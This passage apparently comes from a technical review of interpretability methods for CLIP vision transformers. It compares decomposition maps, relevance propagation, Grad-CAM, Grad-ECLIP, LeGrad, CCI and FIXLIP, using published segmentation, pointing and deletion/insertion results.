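Jiang and colleagues also moved high-norm tokens onto the misleading words in photographs from RTA-100, this time in OpenAI's CLIP. This reduced the share of cases in which the words caused errors from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as blanking out their pixels (7.6%). A token can evidently keep its position but lose the information from the pixels there. The experiment also shows that mixing is limited, because overwriting the tokens at the word's position would not have stopped the attack if information about the word had already spread widely by the middle layers.

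High-norm tokens may be less conspicuous in a decomposition map than in an attention map. For an example image in OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw the outliers clearly in the keys and queries but not in the values, and the decomposition computes contributions from the values. Such tokens may still contribute information about the object. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied DINOv2's registers, which take over the role of the high-norm patches. A few very large coordinates make a register look almost identical for every image, but the normalization before attention shrinks them, and the remaining coordinates can carry information about the particular image.

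Registers have no position in the image, so a decomposition map would omit their contributions, as it does those of the MLPs and the starting vector. Lappe and Giese tested how much this matters in DINOv2 by letting the class token attend only to patches in the last layer. The image representations stayed nearly the same in the small and base models, but not in the two larger ones. In one example from the largest model, the part taken from the patches had a cosine of −0.0092 with the layer's full attention output, so a clean attention map over the patches described almost none of that output. Nobody has reported the same test for CLIP, and model size may be a poor guide to the result, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found at least as many high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP-B as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

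### What the class token reads at different depths

*HERO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the class token's attention maps across the layers of two CLIP models. In ViT-B, the maps from layers 1 to 6 resemble one another, as do those from layers 7 to 12, but the two groups have little in common. The maps in ViT-L also form two groups, with the break between layers 12 and 13. In the ViT-B models, the break comes at about the depth where Jiang and colleagues saw the high-norm tokens appear.

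In two photographs that Li and colleagues examined layer by layer in ViT-L, attention began on textures and background, settled on the main objects before the midpoint, and then concentrated on a few background tokens until near the end. Two photographs are too few to establish a rule, but a separate experiment fits the pattern. They gave LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives CLIP's patch tokens, only a tenth of the tokens for each image. GPT-4o rated the resulting captions 3.6 out of 5 for getting objects right when the tokens were chosen by how much the class token attended to them in layers 4 to 8, and 1.9 when they were chosen by its attention in layers 12 to 23. The captions based on the later layers described the scene as a whole better.

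The last four attention layers, which supply most of the direct effects, all belong to the second group. *TraceCLIP* nevertheless found the brightest contribution inside the named object's box about two thirds of the time. This is compatible with background tokens dominating the attention map, because such tokens can still contribute little to the score for a particular text.

### Whether a token keeps its place

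Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, trained a linear classifier at every layer of LLaVA's CLIP ViT-L/14 to predict each token's row and column. Position was easy to decode in the early layers but had largely vanished by the final ones.

This is weaker evidence of mixing than it sounds, because a token might still describe the dog's ear in its own square after losing the information that the square is in row 5. The position probes can't distinguish that case from mixing, but another experiment in the same paper can. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced some of the visual tokens with an average token before they reached the language model, then asked the model to list the objects in the picture or draw a box around one. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.

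| Tokens replaced | Share of tokens (%) | Object named (%) | Box score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.10 | 35.34 |
| High-norm | 1 | 59.48 | 35.07 |
| Random | 8 | 56.58 | 35.09 |
| On the object | 8 | 19.44 | 5.92 |
| On the object, plus one ring of neighbors | 14 | 11.25 | 0.73 |
| On the object, plus two rings | 21 | 10.59 | 0.34 |

Even at the end of CLIP's encoder, the tokens on an object still hold most of the information the language model uses. A contribution credited to the dog's patch will therefore usually be related to the dog.

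Some information does leak into other tokens, since the model still named the object in 19.44% of cases without any of the object's own tokens. Context can't easily account for all of these cases, because the researchers had dropped photographs in which the models still found the object after it was painted out. Replacing one ring of neighboring tokens as well lowered the rate by another 8 points, and a second ring hardly changed it. This suggests that much of the leaked information is right next to the object, which would blur a heatmap's edges without moving its peak. High-norm tokens could in principle carry information much further, but replacing them made no difference to either task. That result may reflect the tasks more than CLIP itself, whose class token attends heavily to these tokens.

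### Effects that pass through later layers

In the sky example, the first attention layer adds nothing to the class token, so its direct effect is zero. Without that layer, the sky token would have no evidence to pass on and the score would fall from 0.74 to 0.10. The mean ablations of direct effects did not test this kind of indirect effect.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, extended their earlier decomposition by one step. If a neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i$ at token $i$, it adds $p_i w_n$ to that token, where $w_n$ is a fixed direction. Its second-order effect is what the class token later picks up from these additions through the heads of all the following layers:

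$$\phi_n = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w_n$$

They measured these effects in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 by replacing the effects of all the neurons in a layer at once with their averages. ImageNet accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. MLPs that seem almost irrelevant when judged only by their direct effects therefore supply much of the late heads' input.

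Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of the images. Its effect stayed close to a single direction in the joint space, which the researchers described with a few texts. Many neurons combine unrelated things. For example, one in layer 9 writes toward both "yacht" and "cabriolet". To check that these descriptions reflect how CLIP works, the researchers used them to design pictures that CLIP should misclassify. For the pair "dog" and "deer", CLIP misclassified 22.7 of 100 generated pictures, against 0.3 when the descriptions came from random neurons. For the other four pairs of classes, it misclassified between 5.3 and 8.0.

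Second-order effects can also overstate how much the network depends on a layer. For layer 9, averaging these effects in the final sum lowered accuracy to 29.6%. When the researchers instead averaged the neurons' activations and let the rest of the network respond, accuracy was 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair, in which other components make up for the missing ones. They prefer the second-order measure because self-repair hides what a neuron does. That is a good reason if the aim is to describe the neuron, but 52.3% is the relevant number for predicting what CLIP would do without the layer's image-specific signals.

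The activations also locate objects well. Averaging the activations of the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that best matched a class name gave a mean intersection over union of 59.0 on ImageNet photographs, slightly above the decomposition map's 58.1. These neurons act on tokens that have already been mixed several times, so the result is further evidence that most late tokens still mainly represent their own part of the image. The test measures only localization, and the formula leaves out any neuron that works by changing where later heads attend.

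### Following the content back to the pixels

A method can only trace the sky token back to the dog if it also traces the first layer. Three ways of tracing that layer give very different maps for the example.

| | Dog | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contributions | 0.10 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gradient times attention, both layers | 0.51 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The same, with the score multiplied by 100 | 4,106 | 0 | 64 |
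| Starting evidence times its gradient, attention weights fixed | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient-times-attention rule accounts for the route through the sky token and raises the dog from 0.10 to 0.51. It still ranks the sky first, because it is based on the assumption that every token retains relevance of its own, and it does not measure whether the sky's original content was useful. With the larger score, the dog ranks first, but only because the rule depends on units. When the starting layer is the last one, as is usual for CLIP, the relevance map is the same as the first row.

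The last row is right because the example is linear once the attention weights are fixed, but CLIP is nonlinear even then. A patch's pixels pass through 11 MLPs and more than 20 normalizations before the last attention layer. LRP needs a convention for each of these, whereas the decomposition needs one only for the final normalization. Fixing the attention weights also leaves out why the network used the sky token for storage, which may well have been because the sky's pixels are plain. AttnLRP passes relevance back through the queries and keys, so it could assign some relevance to the sky for that.

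Listing multi-step routes separately, as the decomposition does for single steps, soon becomes impractical. ViT-B/16 has about 369 million routes per image through exactly two attention layers, not counting those that also pass through an MLP.

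## Whether these maps are more faithful than gradient-weighted activation maps

Every way of tracing information back through CLIP's layers depends on conventions, so a derivation alone can't establish which map is right. Researchers therefore test the maps by comparing them with outlines of the named object, or by altering the image or the network and measuring how CLIP's output changes. Decomposition maps beat Grad-CAM on both kinds of test in almost every published comparison. Relevance maps beat it less consistently, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the chosen settings.

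### Segmenting ImageNet photographs

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the decomposition map on segmentation, using 4,276 ImageNet photographs and captions that name the object. They report mean intersection over union (IoU), pixel accuracy (the share of pixels on the correct side of the outline) and mean average precision. Unlike the other two, average precision needs no threshold, because it depends only on how the map ranks the pixels.

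| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 |
| Attention rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 |
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Decomposition map | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |

The decomposition map scores highest on all three measures, and its mean IoU is 10 points above Grad-CAM's. Relevance propagation scores higher than Grad-CAM on two measures and slightly lower on pixel accuracy. Raw attention does not use the caption but still has a higher average precision than Grad-CAM, so a method can score well here by finding the main object, whatever the text.

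Gandelsman and colleagues also corrected the decomposition map by subtracting the average map for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but they probably didn't do this for the other methods. They write that they produced the baseline segmentations "in the same manner", which doesn't settle whether that included the subtraction. They can't have subtracted the average for rollout and raw attention, whose maps are the same for every class, because that would leave zero everywhere. For Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, the correction would have required 1,000 backward passes per image, or more than four million in total. The paper gives no scores for the uncorrected decomposition map, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from the subtraction.

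*LeGrad* contains a second version of this comparison, for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 model. Its figures for the other methods match the table above to the second decimal, but the mean IoU of the decomposition map, which it lists as "TextSpan" after the algorithm for labeling heads, drops from 54.50 to 40.26, below Grad-CAM's. The map's average precision hardly changes, at 81.4, so it seems to rank pixels about equally well in both versions. The threshold is the most likely cause of the difference, because *LeGrad* cuts every map at 0.5, and a map can rank pixels well even if few of them exceed that value. A later paper by the researchers who introduced the decomposition map gives it a mean IoU of 58.1 on ImageNet photographs, about 18 points higher than *LeGrad* does.

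It is also unclear which relevance method the table includes. Gandelsman and colleagues cite the 2021 LRP-based paper for that row, but *LeGrad* attributes the same three numbers to the later gradient-times-attention rule, so one of the labels is probably wrong. This matters little for the ranking, because the two methods performed about equally on models that use only self-attention.

### Scenes with several objects

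*LeGrad* also reports a harder localization test on OpenImagesV7, a set of varied photographs in which people have marked individual points as belonging to an object or not. The test covers 36,702 images and 5,827 class labels. It uses only the classes present in each image and again thresholds the maps at 0.5.

| Mean IoU on the marked points | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
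| Attention rollout | 8.75 | 6.85 | 5.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.72 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| Gradient-times-attention rule | 5.87 | 2.51 | 9.49 |
| Decomposition map | 9.44 | 21.73 | 23.74 |
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 |

The decomposition map scores only slightly higher than Grad-CAM on the smallest model but much higher on the larger two. The gradient-times-attention rule scores lower than Grad-CAM on two of the three. Such low scores suggest that the fixed threshold is a problem here as well. If one patch is much brighter than the rest, almost everything else falls below half its value and counts as background. LeGrad averages gradients over many tokens and layers, which tends to spread out the brightness, so part of its large advantage may come from the threshold suiting its maps.

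### Grad-ECLIP's answer to sparse attention

Zhao and colleagues trace the poor performance of relevance propagation on CLIP to its attention maps. A softmax gives nearly all the weight to a few patches, so any method that multiplies by the attention weights loses the others. Their method, Grad-ECLIP, starts from the value vectors instead:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}$$

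Here $v_{ic}$ is coordinate $c$ of patch $i$'s value vector, and $o_c$ is the same coordinate of the attention layer's output at the class token. The gradient $w_c$ measures how much that coordinate matters to the score. The spatial weight $\lambda_i$ replaces the attention weight. Zhao and colleagues compute it by rescaling the inner products of the query and the keys to run from 0 to 1, without a softmax.

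If three patches have inner products of 2, 6 and 10, a softmax gives them weights of about 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.98, while rescaling gives 0, 0.5 and 1. Rescaling counts the second patch half as much as the third, although the class token's attention to it was less than a fiftieth as strong. The rescaled map highlights more of the image, but a sparse map isn't wrong if the class token attended to only a few patches.

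When Zhao and colleagues put the true softmax weights back, the map looked like raw attention. They didn't run deletion tests on that version, which is the closest to the last layer's contributions. They did test a version with every $\lambda_i$ set to 1, and it performed only slightly worse than the full method on ImageNet.

The localization test used 12,419 ImageNet photographs from 919 categories, with the objects outlined. Grad-ECLIP's brightest point lay on the object in 89.0% of them, against 47.1% for the gradient-times-attention rule and 18.5% for Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the outlines more than those of the gradient-times-attention rule, with a mean IoU of 0.125 against 0.089. CLIP Surgery, which alters CLIP's attention layers to get cleaner patch maps, had the highest overlap at 0.347, ahead of Grad-ECLIP's 0.287.

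Even measures with the same name may not be comparable between papers. Raw attention has a pixel accuracy of 65.67% in the comparison by Gandelsman and colleagues but only 2.78% in this one. A map that marks almost nothing as foreground should still be right about most of the background, so the lower figure probably counts only pixels on the object.

Zhao and colleagues warn that localization scores don't measure faithfulness, and the SigLIP results in *LeGrad* illustrate this. The gradient-times-attention rule localizes objects worse than Grad-CAM on OpenImagesV7 (1.94 against 6.97). But in perturbation tests on ImageNet, removing the patches it ranks highest lowers the model's accuracy much more than removing the patches Grad-CAM ranks highest.

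### What happens when the bright pixels go

Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness with a ViT-B/16 CLIP model on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the correct class as the caption for each map. They deleted or inserted 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps, so each test covers half the image. They repeated the tests on MS COCO, measuring how often CLIP could still match the altered photographs with their captions. The table gives the area under the curve for the top-ranked answer.

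| Method | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | COCO image retrieval, deletion | COCO image retrieval, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 0.171 | 0.125 |
| Attention rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 0.195 | 0.129 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.172 | 0.103 |
| Gradient-times-attention rule | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.171 | 0.154 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.179 | 0.142 |
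| MaskCLIP (values of the last layer) | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.125 | 0.158 |

On deletion, the gradient-times-attention rule and Grad-CAM are nearly tied on both datasets. When any of CLIP's top five classes counts as correct, Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on ImageNet, at 0.563 against 0.573 (lower is better). On insertion, the gradient-times-attention rule is clearly better. These results support calling its maps more faithful only in the sense that CLIP needs fewer of the highlighted pixels to classify an image correctly. They don't establish that CLIP depends more on those pixels than on the ones Grad-CAM highlights.

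CLIP Surgery ties with Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet insertion and is much worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery's maps are almost equally bright over the whole object, so deletion doesn't start with the pixels that matter most.

The curves measure classification accuracy, but each map explains the score for one caption. An accurate map may therefore do worse on the curves if it highlights a patch that raises all 1,000 class scores equally.

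The reported p-values also don't measure how much the ranking would vary with another set of photographs. To compute them, Zhao and colleagues pair the two best methods' results at each of the 100 steps, but neighboring steps on a curve come from nearly the same altered images.

Zhao and colleagues ran a user study with unaltered images, asking 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a picture. They were right 67.6% of the time without a map and 80.0% with Grad-ECLIP maps. Everyone guessed without maps first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.065. The study included no other kind of map, so it can't show whether Grad-ECLIP maps help more than Grad-CAM maps.

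### A deletion test of the decomposition map

*LeGrad* tested decomposition maps by deletion, which neither Gandelsman and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues did. It removes the highest-ranked regions first (positive perturbation) or the lowest-ranked first (negative perturbation) until 90% of the pixels are gone. The test covers the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and four sizes of OpenCLIP model. The table shows the areas for negative and positive perturbation, using maps for the correct class. "Grad-CAM on attention" weights the last layer's attention maps instead of the tokens.

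| Method | ViT-B/16 (neg. / pos.) | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 44.36 / 23.03 | 40.46 / 29.46 | 49.37 / 32.91 | 38.44 / 48.72 |
| Raw attention | 46.97 / 20.23 | 47.14 / 23.49 | 54.42 / 29.25 | 56.56 / 31.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 45.26 / 22.86 | 47.08 / 22.68 | 45.48 / 40.91 | 40.98 / 56.31 |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 39.68 / 34.12 | 45.84 / 31.03 | 51.65 / 36.56 | 54.74 / 39.27 |
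| Gradient-times-attention rule | 49.28 / 17.70 | 50.37 / 20.14 | 56.56 / 26.16 | 58.27 / 28.45 |
| Decomposition map | 52.81 / 14.26 | 54.42 / 16.12 | 61.91 / 19.14 | 64.95 / 21.06 |
| LeGrad | 52.27 / 13.97 | 54.48 / 15.23 | 61.72 / 18.26 | 64.67 / 20.28 |

The perturbation tests in *LeGrad* are the best available evidence that decomposition maps are more faithful than Grad-CAM. Decomposition maps beat both Grad-CAM and the gradient-times-attention rule on both tests at every model size. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to favor decomposition maps, whose results are nearly the same as LeGrad's own. *LeGrad* describes its method as slightly superior on negative perturbation, but in its table the decomposition map is slightly ahead on that test for three of the four models, and LeGrad is slightly ahead on positive perturbation for all four.

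A random ranking would give the same area for both tests on average. Grad-CAM is better than random on ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, barely better on ViT-H/14, and worse on ViT-bigG/14. Rollout also fails on ViT-bigG/14, the largest model. When each map is scored by its negative area minus its positive area, the gap between Grad-CAM and the decomposition map therefore grows with model size, from 16 points on ViT-B/16 to 59 on ViT-bigG/14.

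*LeGrad* doesn't specify whether the average class map was subtracted from its decomposition maps. Subtracting it would help in a test of accuracy, because accuracy depends on differences between classes.

In LeGrad's ablation on ViT-L/14, using gradients of only the final layer's score, without clamping, gives 47.81 and 20.80, about as good as Grad-CAM. Computing a separate score at every layer improves these to 52.01 and 16.80, and setting negative gradients to zero accounts for the rest of LeGrad's improvement. Using scores from intermediate layers therefore helps predict which regions CLIP's answer depends on, even though CLIP doesn't output those scores.

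### Hiding patches inside the network

Deleted pixels have to be replaced with something. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) avoids this when computing its maps by hiding patches inside the network. Its method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), groups patches with similar vectors into a handful of clusters. For each cluster, it blocks all attention to the cluster's patches in every layer and records how far the similarity score falls. Every patch in a cluster gets the same value, the cluster's share of the total fall.

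This intervention includes indirect effects, which the decomposition map leaves out. In the earlier example of a dog stored in the sky token, the decomposition map gave the sky 0.64 and the dog 0.10. If we hide the dog patch in both layers, the sky token has no dog information to collect, and the score falls by the full 0.74. Hiding the sky patch lowers the score by only 0.24, because the class token then shifts its attention to the other two patches and takes the dog information directly from the dog patch. CCI would therefore correctly rank the dog first.

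On ImageNet, CCI's area under the curve is 0.181 in the deletion test, against 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP, and 0.418 in the insertion test, against 0.384. The difference is larger on COCO image retrieval, where the deletion area is 0.106 for CCI and 0.267 for Grad-ECLIP when the top five answers are counted. This makes sense because CCI measures the effect of removing a region, which should predict the effect of removing its pixels better than a gradient does.

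The margin is less certain, because Agarwal and colleagues probably copied their figures for the earlier methods from Zhao and colleagues. The two sets agree to three decimals. Agarwal and colleagues' own test replaces deleted pixels with random noise and starts insertion from a blank canvas, so the comparison is fair only if the copied figures come from tests that did the same. They criticize other methods for depending on what replaces the missing pixels, but their evaluation depends on it too. CCI also divides by the total fall in the score, which is a weakness when a caption fits the image badly. Hiding clusters may then raise the score on balance, and dividing by a negative total reverses the ranking.

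Agarwal and colleagues also changed the backgrounds of photographs, which tests CLIP's reliance on them without a heatmap. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, but it barely fell for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others. The editing model may have caused some of the drop by distorting the objects, but the large differences between classes suggest that CLIP relies on the usual surroundings much more for some objects than for others. A map that faithfully highlighted those surroundings would score worse on a segmentation test.

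*PCLM* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a localization study, compares CCI, Grad-ECLIP, LeGrad, CLIP Surgery and two kinds of Grad-CAM on 5,047 searches for objects that cover less than 5% of the picture. In one photograph of a small boat, CCI highlights several areas around the boat and has an average precision of 17.0%, while the paper's own method has 96.5%.

However, their method doesn't explain CLIP's score. It uses five example images with outlined boats instead of a caption, and looks for patches that resemble the boats more than their backgrounds. It also enlarges nine overlapping sections of the picture and processes each separately. On the three datasets of everyday scenes, its average precision is 5.63 to 13.23 points higher than the best text-based method's. It's a better way to find boats, but CCI's map may still better reflect how CLIP scored "A photo of a boat." The study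 doesn't include the decomposition map and measures only localization. *TraceCLIP*, also from 2026, uses a pointing test for contributions, which also can't establish whether they are faithful.

### Masked images and redundant evidence

When a deletion test replaces half the pixels with noise, accuracy may fall because evidence for the class is missing or because the picture no longer resembles CLIP's training photographs. The map also affects how unusual the picture becomes. If its brightest pixels are scattered, deleting them damages every part of the picture a little, while a compact map leaves most of it intact. Two maps that identify equally important evidence could therefore get different scores. Blocking attention avoids artificial pixels, but CLIP is ordinarily trained with all patches present, so this also differs from its training conditions.

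Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, treat this problem as a choice of which masked inputs to count. Their method, FIXLIP, uses ideas from cooperative game theory, in which the image patches and the words of the caption are players who produce the similarity score together. It hides random sets of patches and words, records the score each time, and fits the formula

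$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

where $M$ is the set of patches and words left visible. Each $e_i$ is the value of one player alone, and each $e_{ij}$ is what two players add or take away when both are visible.

The method keeps each patch and word with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$ about half the input is missing, while a larger $p$ gives more weight to nearly complete images and captions. Assigning player $i$ the value $e_i + p\sum_j e_{ij}$ reduces an explanation to an ordinary heatmap.

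A small example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose either the head or the body of a dog is enough for CLIP to recognize it. The score for "a dog" is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.28 with one visible and 0.30 with both visible. The formula fits these scores exactly with $e_0 = 0.10$, a value of 0.18 for each part and an interaction of −0.16. The heatmap gives each part 0.10 at $p = 0.5$, but only 0.036 at $p = 0.9$.

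Removing the head from the full picture, as in a deletion test, lowers the image-text score by 0.02, but adding it to an empty picture, as in an insertion test, raises the score by 0.18. Both numbers are correct, but a map with one value per patch can't represent both, so its faithfulness score depends partly on which test a researcher runs.

The interactions also include word-patch pairs, which relevance maps and decomposition maps can't provide. For ViT-B/16 with 196 patches and 30 text tokens, there are 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 combine a patch with a text token. Because CLIP encodes images and texts separately, scoring all 10,000 combinations of 100 masked images and 100 masked captions takes only 200 encodings. Baniecki and colleagues report that FIXLIP and similar methods outperform single-patch attributions on COCO and ImageNet, using pointing, insertion and deletion tests that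 they extended to pairs. This is evidence that single-patch maps omit real interactions, but it doesn't rank relevance maps, decomposition maps and Grad-CAM against one another.

### How baseline settings change the ranking

Grad-CAM has no standard form for vision transformers. Zhao and colleagues apply it to the second-to-last layer, whereas *LeGrad* uses layer 8 of ViT-B/16 because that worked best. Grad-CAM beats raw attention on both deletion and insertion in Zhao and colleagues' ImageNet tests, but loses to it on both perturbation tests with ViT-B/16 in *LeGrad*. The two papers use different models, layers and ranges of pixels removed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

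Grad-CAM's results also depend on whether its average of gradients over positions includes the class token. In *LeGrad*, including it changes the result on ViT-B/16 from 41.29 and 24.20 to 45.26 and 22.86. The main comparison uses the better version, which is fair to Grad-CAM.

One of *LeGrad*'s results for Grad-CAM is hard to explain. On ViT-B/16, maps for the correct class give 45.26 and 22.86, but maps for the class the model predicted give 32.01 and 36.52, which is worse than a random ranking. For every other method, the two versions differ by at most two points. The model predicts the correct class for about 70% of these images, and for those images the two maps should be identical. Perhaps the two results used different settings. The predicted-class figures alone would make Grad-CAM look useless on this model.

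Relevance propagation depends on the starting layer. Zhao and colleagues and *LeGrad* both describe the gradient-times-attention rule as carrying relevance through the network. Neither reports results for a version limited to the last layer, although that version is the usual default in public code for CLIP. Grad-ECLIP uses only the last layer of the image encoder because that gave the best results. On COCO image retrieval, its insertion area minus its deletion area is 0.033 with one layer, which ranks first, and −0.147 with all 12, well below Grad-CAM's −0.069. The number of layers may also explain part of the relevance map's poor results.

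Changing the layers in which CCI blocks attention can reverse its result. Agarwal and colleagues block attention in every layer, but Ye and colleagues list the version they evaluated as masking clusters only in the final block. In the example with the dog and the sky, hiding the dog only in the last layer lowers the score by just 0.03, because the sky token already contains the evidence by then. Hiding the sky still lowers it by 0.24, so this version of CCI would rank the sky first.

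The table below lists the main results, with Grad-CAM's score from the same comparison in parentheses. Lower is better for deletion and positive perturbation, and higher is better for everything else.

| Method | Test | Model | Result (Grad-CAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | Segmentation, mean IoU | CLIP, version not named | 47.47 (44.50) |
| Relevance propagation | Pointing, % | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 47.1 (18.5) |
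| Relevance propagation | Deletion / insertion | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.336 / 0.361 (0.342 / 0.268) |
| Relevance propagation | Positive perturbation | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 17.70 (22.86) |
| Decomposition map, average subtracted | Segmentation, mean IoU | CLIP, version not named | 54.50 (44.50) |
| Decomposition map, fixed threshold | Segmentation, mean IoU | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 40.26 (44.50) |
| Decomposition map | Positive perturbation | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 14.26 (22.86) |
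| LeGrad | Positive perturbation | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 13.97 (22.86) |
| Grad-ECLIP | Deletion / insertion | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.246 / 0.384 (0.342 / 0.268) |
| CCI | Deletion / insertion | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.181 / 0.418 (0.342 / 0.268) |
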